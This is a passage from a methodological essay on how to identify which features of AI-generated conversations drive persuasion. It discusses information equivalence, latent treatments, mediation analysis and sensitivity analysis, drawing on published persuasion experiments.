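Close reading of the transcripts suggests factors that earlier experiments did not test. If believers reject evidence because it comes from the government, for example, researchers could randomly assign the AI to support the same claims with either official or independent sources.

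## When one instruction changes several features, which one did the work?

Comparing randomly assigned prompts avoids most of the problems of comparing individual transcripts, but an instruction to use facts may also make replies longer, more confident or less accurate, and any of these changes could affect how persuasive the replies are. Researchers have good evidence that arms with more factual claims tend to persuade people more, but much weaker evidence that the claims cause the difference.

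### What crediting one feature requires

Suppose an instruction adds 10 factual claims to a conversation and increases persuasion by 3 points. That is 0.30 points per claim. But if the instruction also makes the AI sound more confident, and confidence accounts for 1 of the 3 points, each claim adds only 0.20 points. The 0.30 figure is right only if the instruction affects belief only through the number of claims, an assumption economists call an exclusion restriction. Random assignment doesn't guarantee that this assumption holds, because it balances the participants but doesn't control how the model carries out the instruction.

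An instruction to a language model rarely changes just one feature of its output. The information prompt that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* also made the claims of both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 less accurate. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that prompts for different persuasive styles also produce texts of very different lengths.

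Political scientists have met the same difficulty in surveys. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, repeated an experiment in which Americans read about a country developing nuclear weapons and said whether they would support using force against it. Some participants read that the country was a democracy, and others read that it was not. People may be reluctant to attack a country because it is a democracy, but they may also assume that a democracy is in Europe or trades with the United States, and be reluctant for those reasons.

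The democracy version and the other version have information equivalence if each reader would believe the same things about the rest of the scenario whichever version they read. Dafoe and colleagues tested this by asking 3,080 Americans about ten background characteristics of the country, such as its wealth, main religion and trade. With the basic text, average beliefs about all ten differed between the versions.

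People may guess what a chatbot is like from how it writes. If an instruction makes the AI cite many statistics and people conclude that it is knowledgeable, that belief is part of how the facts persuade them. But if the same instruction also makes the AI write stiffly and people conclude that it isn't listening, the resulting loss of persuasion comes from the stiff writing rather than the facts.

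*Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, by Fong and Grimmer, focuses on what the text contains, whereas Dafoe and colleagues focus on what readers infer. A latent treatment is a feature, such as negativity in a campaign advertisement, that researchers can change only by changing the text. Let Y(t, u) be a reader's response when that feature is present (t = 1) or absent (t = 0) and u describes the other features that matter. The effect of the feature is the average of Y(1, u) − Y(0, u) over the values of u found in the texts. Comparing texts with and without the feature estimates this effect if the other features are equally common in both sets, or if they have no effect on the response.

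Fong and Grimmer illustrate the problem with hypothetical advertisements in which negativity lowers turnout by an average of 8 percentage points. Discussing policy raises turnout, but only a quarter of the negative advertisements do so, compared with two-thirds of the others. Comparing turnout between people shown negative advertisements and people shown the others therefore gives a 10.7-point reduction, even though people were randomly assigned to advertisements.

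They also reviewed 51 articles that used text as a treatment, published in two leading political science journals between 2015 and 2019. In 29, another feature of the text could have produced the effect, and 47 used only one text for each condition. AI persuasion experiments partly avoid this second weakness because the model writes a new conversation for each participant. This variety averages out accidental differences in wording, but not changes that the prompt causes every time.

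### Do more claims make an AI more persuasive?

In the 2025 experiments, prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. The correlation of 0.76 is very uncertain because each of the four sets of conversations has only eight averages, one per prompt.

The slope is more precise than the correlation, but much of it probably comes from the difference between the information prompt, which consistently produced the most claims, and the other seven prompts. The slope would look the same if the information prompt had worked by making the AI sound like an expert.

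Hackenburg and colleagues also analysed all of their randomized conditions together, including the choice of model and training method. A machine-learning model predicted the average number of claims in each condition, and a regression used those predictions to predict people's final opinions. Claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion that the conditions could explain, and for 75% among models that companies had trained for release. But a model that knows more facts may also explain them better, and this analysis would attribute the effect of the better explanations to the number of claims.

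If claims alone caused the change in persuasion, other changes that add or remove claims should affect persuasion by a similar amount per claim. The table applies the rate of 0.30 points per claim to five such changes. The reward-model rows come from the 2025 experiments, the coaching and speed rows from *AI out-persuades expert humans*, and the last row from *Just the Facts*.

| What changed | Claims per conversation | Predicted change in persuasion | Actual change in persuasion |
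|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model added to Llama | +1.15 | +0.3 | +2.3 |
| Reward model added to commercial models (third experiment) | +0.32 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| Coaching for human debaters | +1.6 | +0.5 | +1.0 (−0.5 to 2.5) |
| Limits on the AI's speed and length | About −25 | −7.5 | −4.2 (−5.5 to −2.8) |
| Instruction to be concise | About −8 | −2.4 | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |

Only the coaching result fits the prediction, and its interval is wide. The reward model increased Llama's persuasiveness by nearly seven times as much as predicted from the extra claims, so it probably selected replies that were better in other ways too. The concise conversations that Costello and colleagues tested were predicted to lose 2.4 points, but the interval excludes a loss that large. Those conversations were about conspiracy theories, where one well-chosen fact may matter more than it does in a policy debate.

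Diminishing returns could explain part of the mismatch. Going from 2 claims to 4 may increase persuasion more than going from 35 to 37, and in the 2026 study Hackenburg and colleagues used a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling has the same effect. The limits on speed and length cut the number of claims to about a third and lowered persuasion by 4.2 points. On that scale, adding 1.15 claims to the 2025 average of 5.6 would increase persuasion by about 0.7 points, still less than a third of the reward model's effect on Llama.

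In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 conditions, including AI models and groups of human persuaders. The number of claims was strongly associated with persuasion across these conditions (R² = 0.89, approximate 95% interval 0.67 to 0.97). But the AI models also wrote longer and faster replies than the people did, so persuasion might correlate about as strongly with speed.

Claims explained 89% of the variation among the human groups too, but there were only four groups. If claims and persuasion were unrelated, four points would still show a correlation this strong about 6% of the time. The groups also differed in skill and preparation. The elite debaters had nearly nine years of competitive experience on average and did about eight hours of paid research, while the randomly recruited persuaders had no time to prepare.

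Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether length alone explained the persuasion by putting the number of claims and the number of words into the same statistical model. The number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion, which is evidence against that explanation. The result doesn't rule out the influence of features that tend to accompany claims, such as precision or a confident tone.

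Even if claims are the cause, they could work in several ways. Each one might persuade people a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing. Or people might treat the length of the list as a sign of a strong case, in which case padding a reply with weak claims would work.

### Does it matter whether the claims are true?

For the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also regressed persuasion on the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones. The coefficient for inaccurate claims estimates how persuasion changes when a false claim replaces a true one. It was not significantly positive in any of the three experiments, so they found no sign that false claims persuade people more than true ones.

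This is a weak test, because true and false claims tend to increase together. Hackenburg and colleagues used a machine-learning model to pick the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive. In those conversations, the AI made 22.1 claims on average and 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% in the average condition. That is roughly 16 true claims instead of 5, and 7 false claims instead of 1. If few conditions have many claims and few errors, a regression has little information for separating the effects of true and false claims.

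Fine-tuning raised the share of accurate claims in Llama's conversations by 4.9 percentage points without significantly changing how persuasive they were. But it may also have changed the model's style, and the effects of the two changes on persuasion could have cancelled each other out.

In the 2026 study, the number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation between conditions, compared with 89% for the number of all claims. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the number of claims drives persuasion whether or not the claims are accurate. The difference is hard to interpret because there were only 13 conditions and the approximate intervals overlap (36% to 92% for accurate claims, 67% to 97% for all claims). Fact-checking errors would also lower the 75% figure, especially if the checker was harsher on some models than on others.

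Participants' perceptions are better evidence. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and people can't discount a false claim they don't recognize as false.

Accuracy may still matter because an AI that has to be accurate can run out of things to say, as it may have done when it argued for false conspiracy theories.

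### An AI slowed to human speed

The clearest case of one intervention changing several features is the 2026 arm that matched the AI's reply length and speed to those of the elite debaters, with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per reply. The software drew each delay at random from a bell curve with the extremes cut off.

Length was harder to control. When the prompt asked for a given number of words, some models regularly wrote more and others less. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore reset each model's target every day:

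New target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average word count, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. Suppose E is 51 words and a model has averaged 61 words over the first 40% of conversations. The new target is (51 − 0.4 × 61)/0.6, or about 44 words. If the model averages 44 words over the remaining conversations, its final average will be about 51.

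The formula matches the average length of replies, not the length of each one, so some participants received longer replies than others. The models' replies averaged 55 words. The table compares these models with the unrestricted AI and with the debaters who had practised against it.

| | Unrestricted AI | Restricted AI | Coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 294 | 55 | 59 |
| Seconds before a reply | Less than 1 | 92 | 110 |
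| Turns | 6.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Claims per conversation | About 37 | About 12 | About 4.6 |
| Persuasion compared with unrestricted AI | – | −4.2 points | −4.1 points |

The debaters' 4.6 claims follow from the reported effect of coaching, an increase of 1.6 claims or 54%.

Hackenburg and colleagues had predicted that the limits would mainly affect how informative the AI seemed. Participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points, nearly twice as much as their ratings of feeling understood. Enjoyment fell by 6.4 points, while ratings of how human the partner seemed rose by 7.5.

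These ratings fit the idea that the AI became less persuasive because it gave less information. But people may also judge arguments partly by their length, or rate them as weak because they were not persuaded. With the limits, the AI made fewer claims in total but more per 100 words (about 3.4, compared with 1.9 without the limits).

The comparison with the debaters counts against the claim-count explanation. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive (difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). On the logarithmic scale, at the rate implied by the AI's own loss, its extra claims should have made it about 3.6 points more persuasive. Either the debaters made up for having fewer claims in some other way, or the limits hurt the AI in ways unrelated to claims.

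The delay is one possible source of harm. Participants spent nearly ten minutes of a typical conversation waiting for the restricted AI, and they may have become bored or irritated.

They could also have used the time to think of counterarguments. Hackenburg and colleagues test this possibility indirectly. Psychologists have found that opinions people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner, so if the AI had persuaded people by overwhelming them, its effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders'. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4.

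The AI kept about 14% of its effect and the humans about 5%, so there is no sign that the AI's effect faded faster. But the intervals for the remaining effects are 0.4 to 3.3 points for the AI and −1.1 to 1.9 for the humans, so the humans could have kept a larger share than the AI. Comparing the restricted and unrestricted AI months later would be a better test, because human persuaders differ from an AI in more than speed.

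The limits may also have changed whom people thought they were talking to. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI, and a short reply after a minute and a half looks like a person wrote it. In Tomaino's experiments, people who thought their partner was human argued back more and changed their opinions less. Part of the 4.2-point loss could therefore have come from the AI seeming human, which would violate information equivalence.

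### Separating length, speed and claims

A 2×2 design would separate length from delay. The 2026 study ran two of the four arms.

| | Reply in under a second | Reply after 92 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| **About 294 words** | Tested | Not tested |
| **About 55 words** | Not tested | Tested |

If people need time to counterargue, long replies that arrive slowly should lose much of their advantage. If the amount of information matters, those replies should stay persuasive, and short replies should be weak even when they arrive quickly. Slow delivery might also matter only for long replies, because short ones contain less to argue with.

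If outcomes have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 2,800 conversations would give 80% power to detect a main effect of 2.1 points, half the observed loss. Detecting an interaction of that size would take about 11,400 conversations.

Participants in the two untested arms would quickly realize that they were talking to an AI, because nobody can type 55 words in a second and few people can write 294 in a minute and a half. This would create a new difference between the arms. Telling all participants at the start that they are talking to an AI would keep the arms comparable, but the results would then apply only to people who know this.

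Length and the number of claims would still change together. The unrestricted AI made nearly six claims per reply and the restricted one about two. Another arm could use long, fast replies that make only two claims each and fill the rest with explanation. If these replies persuaded as well as the ones with six claims, the extra claims would be unnecessary. But the explanation might also be persuasive, so the result would be easier to interpret if these replies persuaded less well.

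### Checking what else changed

Researchers can look for unintended changes by measuring features that the instruction should not have affected. Dafoe and colleagues call these placebo tests. If an instruction is meant to change only the number of facts, for example, researchers can check the length, politeness and reading difficulty of the replies, and whether participants thought their partner was human.

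Measuring no change in a feature is good evidence that it stayed the same only if the measure is precise, and researchers can check only the features they think of. They also have to decide which changes to count as part of the ingredient's effect. Fong and Grimmer advise against adjusting for consequences of the feature under study, such as the harsher tone of a negative advertisement. Similarly, if participants find the AI more knowledgeable because it cited more facts, adjusting for that belief would remove part of the effect of the facts.

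Dafoe and colleagues also compared three ways to prevent unintended inferences. Asking people to think about the scenario in the abstract made almost no difference. Specifying details, such as the country's alliances, mainly prevented inferences about those details and closely related ones. The most effective method was to describe an event that left the country's form of government to chance. An assassin shot the president, who either survived, in which case the country stayed a democracy, or died, in which case the army took over.

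A chatbot experiment could use this idea by telling participants that the software sets the reply speed by lottery. They would then have less reason to take a slow reply as a sign of a thoughtful or human partner. But people can still draw inferences from the result of a lottery. When Dafoe and colleagues tested a story about a company that allocated childcare places at random, winners and losers still had different beliefs about the company. They may have reached different conclusions about how many places it offered.

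### Using several prompts and equal lengths

Using several prompts for each ingredient reduces the influence of any single wording. Fong and Grimmer did the same with written texts. For a survey about protesters in Hong Kong, they wrote many versions of a message about earlier American legal commitments, which also let them measure and adjust for other features of the texts. Information about the commitments substantially increased support for the protesters, both in the original experiment and in a replication.

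Averaging over prompts works for features that vary from one prompt to another. If one fact prompt happens to make the AI formal and another makes it chatty, the differences tend to average out. But if all 20 fact prompts make the replies longer, averaging doesn't remove the effect of length.

Making the replies equally long would address that problem, but models in the 2026 study followed length instructions only loosely. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* adds that limiting length through a prompt can make a text less persuasive. Matching lengths also changes what the experiment measures. In a reply of exactly 100 words, every added fact takes the place of an explanation, a story or a friendly remark, so the experiment measures the effect of replacing that material with facts. The result depends on which material the facts replaced.

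### Editing conversations

Editing finished conversations gives more control. Researchers could replace the AI's statistics in a transcript with general statements of the same length, then randomly assign new readers to the original or the edited version. Everything else would stay the same, including the objections and the order of the arguments. No published study appears to have done this with persuasive AI conversations.

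*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) applies a similar method to conversations in which people worked on a task with an AI. The researchers rewrote one of the person's messages, kept the earlier conversation fixed, and had the AI reply again. The rewriting shifted the reply in the predicted direction in four AI models. This supports the idea that participants shape what an AI writes, but the experiment didn't measure anyone's beliefs.

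The experiments on emotional tone and on a warm assistant applied parts of this approach to persuasive texts. The warm assistant's replies were also easier to read, so even careful rewriting can change a second feature.

Editing a whole conversation is harder because the messages depend on one another. If a participant asked where a statistic came from, removing the statistic makes the question puzzling, but removing the question too changes what the participant said.

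An experiment could avoid some of these problems by randomizing individual replies in a live conversation. The AI would write two versions of each reply that differed only in whether they included statistics, and the participant would see one at random and respond naturally. Later replies would depend partly on which version the participant saw, so the cleanest comparison would come from a belief rating taken right after the first randomized reply.

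### Adjusting with the model's internal representations

When researchers can't hold the other features constant, they can try to adjust for them statistically. In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2026) do this using a language model's internal representation of a text, which is the set of numbers the model computes while writing it. These numbers contain the information needed to produce the text, including features that nobody thought to label.

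A freely available model first writes the texts, or reproduces existing ones word for word, and researchers show each text to a randomly chosen person. A second neural network then compresses the first model's internal representation of each text into a short summary of the features, other than the one under study, that help predict people's reactions. Finally, researchers estimate the effect of the feature under study by comparing reactions to texts that differ in that feature but have similar summaries.

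*Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (Imai and Nakamura, 2025) tests this adjustment on photographs of protests. People rate night-time photographs as more violent, partly because those photographs more often show fire, smoke and police. Changing only the time of day should make little difference to the ratings, and the adjustment reduced the estimated effect of night by more than half.

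They also applied the method to 336 political arguments written by other researchers, which covered 12 issues and used 14 kinds of rhetoric. In that experiment, 3,317 people compared pairs of opposing arguments and chose the more persuasive one. This is close to ranking persuasion strategies, but the texts were short arguments, not conversations with an AI.

The method requires separability, which means that the feature of interest can change while the others stay the same. Military service in a politician's biography meets this condition fairly well, because a writer can add it without changing the person's education. The number of claims is harder to separate from length. No 55-word reply can contain 37 claims, so there may be no short text to compare with a long one full of facts. Imai and Nakamura recommend checking for this problem by testing whether the other features almost perfectly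 predict the one under study.

Conversations are a further difficulty because the method assumes that the text depends only on a randomly assigned prompt, while in a chat it also depends on what the participant writes. The method would therefore be easiest to use on single persuasive messages, or on the AI's opening message if the model writes it before the participant has said anything. Even then, it could not adjust for a 92-second delay, because the delay isn't part of the text. The method also needs access to a model's internal representation, which companies don't provide for most commercial models, although researchers could get one by having an open model reproduce the commercial model's text.

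## When does mediation analysis identify a mechanism?

Mediation analysis divides a treatment's effect into the part that runs through a measured variable, such as the number of claims an AI makes, and the part that does not. According to *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative*, leading journals of social and personality psychology rarely publish an issue without such an analysis. The analysis divides the effect correctly only if nothing unmeasured affects both the variable and the outcome, and randomly assigning the treatment does not guarantee that.

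### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose researchers compare a prompt that asks for facts (T = 1) with a basic prompt (T = 0). The mediator, the variable through which the prompt may affect belief, is the number of claims the AI makes. For each participant, M(1) and M(0) are the numbers of claims the AI would make under the two prompts, and Y(t, m) is how much that person's belief would change if the AI had prompt t and made m claims.

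Take someone who would hear 18 claims with the facts prompt and 8 with the basic one. The total effect of the prompt on this person is Y(1, 18) − Y(0, 8). Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011), in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, split an effect like this into two parts:

- Indirect effect = Y(1, 18) − Y(1, 8), the result of hearing 18 claims instead of 8 while the prompt stays the same
- Direct effect = Y(1, 8) − Y(0, 8), the result of changing the prompt while the number of claims stays at 8

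For each participant, the indirect effect is Y(t, M(1)) − Y(t, M(0)) and the direct effect is Y(1, M(t)) − Y(0, M(t)). Researchers average each effect over all participants. The indirect effect at t = 1 and the direct effect at t = 0 add up to the total effect.

Both parts contain Y(1, 8), which nobody can observe for this person because they hear 18 claims with the facts prompt and 8 with the basic prompt. Other people may hear 8 claims with the facts prompt, but they may be people who asked no questions, and their reactions may be a poor guide to this person's. A randomized trial can estimate the average total effect without Y(1, 8), but dividing that effect into two parts requires an assumption about Y(1, 8).

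### The usual method and its assumption

Most researchers estimate the two parts with a pair of regressions:

- M = constant + aT + error
- Y = constant + c′T + bM + error

Here a is the treatment's effect on the mediator, and b is the mediator's association with the outcome among people who received the same treatment. The product a × b estimates the indirect effect, and c′ estimates the direct effect. If the facts prompt adds 10 claims, and each additional claim is associated with 0.2 points more belief change within each arm, the estimated indirect effect is 2 points.

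This interpretation relies on an assumption called sequential ignorability, which has two halves. X stands for characteristics that researchers measured before the treatment, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of":

1. {Y(t′, m), M(t)} ⊥ T | X
2. Y(t′, m) ⊥ M(t) | T = t, X

The first half means that, among people with the same X, the treatment they received is unrelated to how they would respond to any treatment. Random assignment ensures this. The second half means that, among people with the same treatment and the same X, the number of claims they hear is unrelated to how easily they change their minds. Random assignment doesn't ensure this, because it determines which prompt the AI gets, not how many claims the AI makes to each person. Participants influence that number through what they write.

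Imai and colleagues illustrate the problem with an experiment by Brader, Valentino and Suhay, in which a news story about a Latino immigrant made people more anxious and more opposed to immigration. People with a fearful temperament might react with more anxiety and also hold stricter views on immigration. Anxiety and opposition would then be correlated within each experimental group even if anxiety had no effect on opinions.

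No data can refute the second half of the assumption, since there could always be another characteristic that nobody measured. The assumption also rules out common causes that the treatment affects. For example, the facts prompt might make some people more interested in the topic, and interested people might ask for more claims and be easier to persuade. Adjusting for characteristics measured before the treatment would not remove this bias.

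### How curiosity can look like a mechanism

The following example is invented. A prompt T adds 10 claims to a conversation and 5 percentage points to the change in belief. The claims themselves have no effect. Curiosity U, which nobody measured, increases both the number of claims a person hears and how much their belief changes:

- M = 10T + 5U + e
- Y = 5T + 4U + v

U has variance 1, e has variance 25, and U, e and v are independent of one another and of T. M does not appear in the equation for Y, so the true indirect effect is zero and the true direct effect is 5 points.

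Within each arm, the covariance of M and Y is 5 × 4 × 1 = 20, and the variance of M is 5² × 1 + 25 = 50, so the regression gives b = 20/50 = 0.4. Since a = 10, the estimated indirect effect is 10 × 0.4 = 4 points, which leaves an estimated direct effect of 1 point. A researcher would wrongly attribute 80% of the effect to claims, which account for none of it.

Recruiting more people would only bring the estimate closer to 4. Measuring curiosity accurately before the conversation and adding it to the regression would help, because b would then be zero. But if half of the variance in the curiosity scores were random error, b would be 0.27, and the analysis would still attribute 2.7 of the 5 points to claims.

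If the people who draw out more claims are sceptics instead, so that the 4U in the second equation becomes −4U, the estimated indirect effect is −4 points and the direct effect is 9.

### Words of conviction

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used mediation analysis to explain an AI's persuasive advantage over people. In their first experiment, participants answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. During the quiz, some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others with a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

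Participants chose the answer that Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders, a difference of 7.6 percentage points (95% interval 4.7 to 10.6). The researchers then counted five features of the persuaders' messages, including hedges such as "maybe", boosters such as "deeply", and maximizers such as "completely". The table gives the estimated indirect effect of each feature in percentage points, first in a model with that feature alone and then in a model with all five.

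| Feature | Alone | With the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 6.54 (p = .037) | 4.84 (p = .123) |
| Maximizers | 1.53 (p = .003) | 1.41 (p = .005) |
| Boosters | 0.05 (p = .910) | 0.30 (p = .482) |
| Hedges | −0.41 (p = .292) | −0.18 (p = .676) |
| Positive or negative tone | −0.15 (p = .316) | −0.17 (p = .299) |

Maximizers were the only significant mediator in the joint model, but they accounted for less than a fifth of Claude's advantage. The estimate for word count is more than three times as large but much less precise. Claude wrote about 620 more words per quiz than the human persuaders. The published standard error implies that word count typically varied by only about 160 words within each group, so the analysis extrapolates a within-group trend across a gap nearly four times as wide. The analysis therefore gives little reason to think that certainty mattered more than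 length.

Liu and colleagues describe these analyses as exploratory. They warn that they counted words without considering how the persuader used them, and that maximizers may stand in for other features of Claude's writing. The first warning matters especially for a word like "absolutely", because a persuader may write "Absolutely!" to someone who has just agreed. In that case, the agreement would cause the word, not the reverse.

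The quiz design might also have created a misleading association between maximizers and compliance. Participants followed Claude's advice 89% of the time when it argued for the right answer but 46% when it argued for the wrong one. By chance, some people received more truthful advice than others. If persuaders sounded more certain when they were right, those people would have seen more maximizers and also complied more often. The researchers know which advice was truthful, so they could check for this by adjusting for truthfulness.

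In a second experiment, the model DeepSeek v3 used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive, and it had no overall advantage over the human persuaders from the first experiment. The mediation analysis nonetheless estimated that the five features made DeepSeek 3.2 points more persuasive and that everything else made it 4.6 points less persuasive. Liu and colleagues suggest that unmeasured features of DeepSeek's writing made it less persuasive. The analysis may instead have overestimated the benefit of the five features. The indirect and direct effects must add up to the total effect, so overestimating the indirect effect lowers the estimate of the direct effect by the same amount. The people in this comparison also came from two separate experiments rather than a single randomized one, so even the first half of sequential ignorability is doubtful.

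In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether words of conviction explained the AI's advantage on British policy issues. Their AI models used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than the human persuaders, and adjusting for all three did not reduce the AI's advantage. If maximizers persuade people, they would have helped the humans in this study. Certainty therefore isn't a general explanation for why AI persuades better than people. It could still have helped Claude in the quiz, where participants had to choose between two answers and often had little other information. Neither study randomized the wording, which researchers could do by adding or removing words such as "definitely" in otherwise identical replies.

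Hackenburg and colleagues made a similar adjustment for the number of claims, on a logarithmic scale. This shrank the gap between AI and human persuaders to about 1 point, which was no longer significant. They describe the result as consistent with claims accounting for much of the AI's advantage. That caution is appropriate, because adjusting for claims in the invented curiosity example also shrinks a 5-point effect to 1 point, even though the claims have no effect.

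### Rebuttal, sources and rapport in the conspiracy experiment

*Just the Facts* includes both a mediation analysis and randomized arms that address the same question. Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how much the AI's first message used each of 16 strategies, such as building rapport or citing credible sources. They grouped the ratings into five components and analysed 658 people from four arms: the full conversation and the inform-only, concise and no-facts versions. The table shows how much the no-facts prompt changed each component, in standard deviations (SD), and how many points of belief reduction were associated with a one-SD increase in that component.

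| Component | Change under the no-facts prompt | Belief reduction per SD | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | −2.28 | 4.85 (2.29 to 7.25) | −11.07 |
| Sources and experts | −0.97 | 3.24 (1.39 to 5.20) | −3.14 |
| Stories and metaphors | +1.30 | −1.09 (−2.85 to 0.78) | −1.42 |
| Harms and empathy | +0.38 | −0.83 (−2.61 to 0.92) | −0.31 |
| Rapport | +0.16 | −0.11 (−2.19 to 1.86) | −0.02 |

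Only the first two components were significantly associated with belief reduction, and they account for most of the no-facts prompt's estimated indirect effect, a loss of 16.0 points. But the prompt's total effect in this analysis was a loss of only 8.1 points. The estimated direct effect is therefore a gain of 7.9 points (−0.3 to 15.9), as if the prompt had made the AI more persuasive in some way that the five components don't capture.

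A hidden benefit that large is hard to believe. Costello and colleagues point out that the no-facts messages scored far below the others on facts and evidence, so the estimate extrapolates the trend within arms well beyond most of the data. A straight-line estimate will be wrong if each additional bit of rebuttal adds less than the last, or more.

Differences between participants that the analysis did not adjust for could also have inflated the estimate. The AI wrote its first message before the chat began, so participants' later replies could not have shaped it, which is an advantage over coding whole conversations. But the AI had already seen each person's theory and reasons. An obviously false theory gives the AI more to rebut and may also be easier to give up. The analysis adjusted for how strongly people believed their theory at the start, but not for how false it was. Costello and colleagues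 had another model rate each theory's accuracy, so that adjustment is possible.

The randomized comparison shows, without these assumptions, that the no-facts prompt weakened the conversation's effect. But it can't show how much of the loss came from removing rebuttal and how much from removing sources, because the prompt removed both. The mediation analysis estimates the two separately, but their associations did not differ significantly from each other (4.85 against 3.24, p = .269).

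The randomized arms provide a useful check on the mediation result for rapport. The inform-only prompt reduced rapport by 1.33 SD but facts and evidence by only 0.36 SD, and belief fell by about as much as in the full conversation (a difference of 0.2 points, interval −4.3 to 4.5). If only the change in rapport mattered, an SD of rapport would account for about 0.1 points (interval −3.3 to 3.4). The mediation analysis gives a similar estimate, but its interval is narrower, about 2 points either way, because it assumes that rapport is as good as random within each arm.

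A component's name can also be misleading. "Facts and evidence" covers offering alternative explanations, pointing out inconsistencies, presenting conflicting evidence and encouraging critical thinking. Within the full-conversation arm, messages that scored higher on this component tended to contain fewer specific factual claims (a correlation of −0.30). Across all eight arms the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.14, partly because the no-facts prompt lowered both the scores and the number of claims.

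In a separate analysis of 1,963 conversations from both experiments, each additional specific factual claim was associated with almost no extra change in belief (−0.003 points, interval −0.10 to 0.09). A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of logical inferences, such as pointing out how many people would have to keep a secret, was associated with an extra 1.5 points of change (0.4 to 2.6). Nobody randomized the type of claim, so these associations have the same weakness as the others, but they suggest that the component measures reasoned rebuttal more than the number of facts.

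### When mediators go together

Persuasive messages tend to have several features at once. According to a post on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, mediation analysis can attribute the effects of omitted mediators to a measured one that correlates with them, and this bias affects nearly all published mediation analyses.

In another invented example, a prompt raises both the number of claims and the AI's confidence by 1 SD. Each SD of claims changes belief by 3 points, while confidence has no effect. The number of claims and confidence have a correlation of 0.6 within each arm.

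| Analysis | Credited to claims | Credited to confidence | Left as direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claims only | 3.0 | – | 0 |
| Confidence only | – | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Both, measured perfectly | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both, with noisy claim counts | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Analysed alone, confidence appears to explain 1.8 of the 3 points. Adding the results of the two separate analyses would attribute 4.8 points to the two features, which is more than the whole effect. A joint analysis gives the right answer if the researchers have measured both features perfectly and left out nothing important. In the last row, random error makes up half of the variance in the claim counts, and the joint analysis attributes the effect almost equally to claims and confidence, although confidence does nothing. This kind of error favours the feature that is easiest to measure, and counting words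 like "completely" is much easier than judging whether an argument is good.

A joint analysis can also be wrong when one mediator causes another. If claims persuade people by making the AI look like an expert, adjusting for perceived expertise removes that part of the claims' effect from the estimate. Imai and colleagues note that in the immigration experiment, beliefs about the economic cost of immigration could make people anxious. The treatment would then affect beliefs that cause both anxiety and opposition to immigration, which violates sequential ignorability even if the researchers measured those beliefs well.

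### How much hidden confounding it would take

Sensitivity analysis shows how much bias from unmeasured causes would change the conclusion, though it does not remove that bias. In the version that Imai and colleagues recommend, researchers choose a value for ρ (rho), the correlation between the errors in the mediator and outcome regressions, and calculate the indirect effect implied by that value. Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is zero, while an unmeasured trait that raises both the mediator and the outcome makes it positive.

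In the curiosity example, suppose belief change has a standard deviation of 20 points within each arm. The estimated indirect effect of 4 points falls to about 2 if ρ is 0.07, and to zero if ρ is 20/(√50 × 20), or about 0.14. Reporting these values would alert readers that a weak common cause could produce the entire estimated effect.

Researchers cannot estimate ρ from the data, so they have to judge which values are plausible. This is easier if they measure likely common causes, such as curiosity, knowledge of the topic and willingness to reconsider, before the conversation. If adjusting for these hardly changes b, a much stronger unmeasured cause is less plausible, but still possible.

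### Why randomizing the mediator is not always enough

Running two separate experiments doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose one randomizes the prompt and measures its effect on the mediator, and the other randomizes the mediator and measures its effect on belief. Imai and colleagues use a hypothetical population to show that these effects can both be positive even if the prompt doesn't persuade people through the mediator. In the version below, the mediator is whether the AI cites a statistic.

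| Share of people | Prompt's effect on citing a statistic | Statistic's effect on being persuaded | Prompt's effect through the statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 60% | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 10% | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

Suppose that, on average, the prompt makes the AI cite more statistics and statistics persuade people. But most people who are persuaded by statistics would hear the same ones with either prompt, while the people who hear a statistic because of the prompt are put off by it. The prompt's average effect through statistics is then negative. Something like this could happen if an AI cites more evidence to people who challenge it and those people resent being corrected.

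A better second experiment randomizes both the prompt and the mediator. Researchers can then estimate the prompt's effect with the mediator held fixed and subtract it from the total effect. The difference equals the average indirect effect if the prompt's direct effect on each person doesn't depend on the mediator's value. An experiment can test whether this holds on average, but not whether it holds for each person. Researchers must also change the mediator without changing anything else, which is difficult even when the mediator is a feature of the text.

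### Holding the mediator fixed

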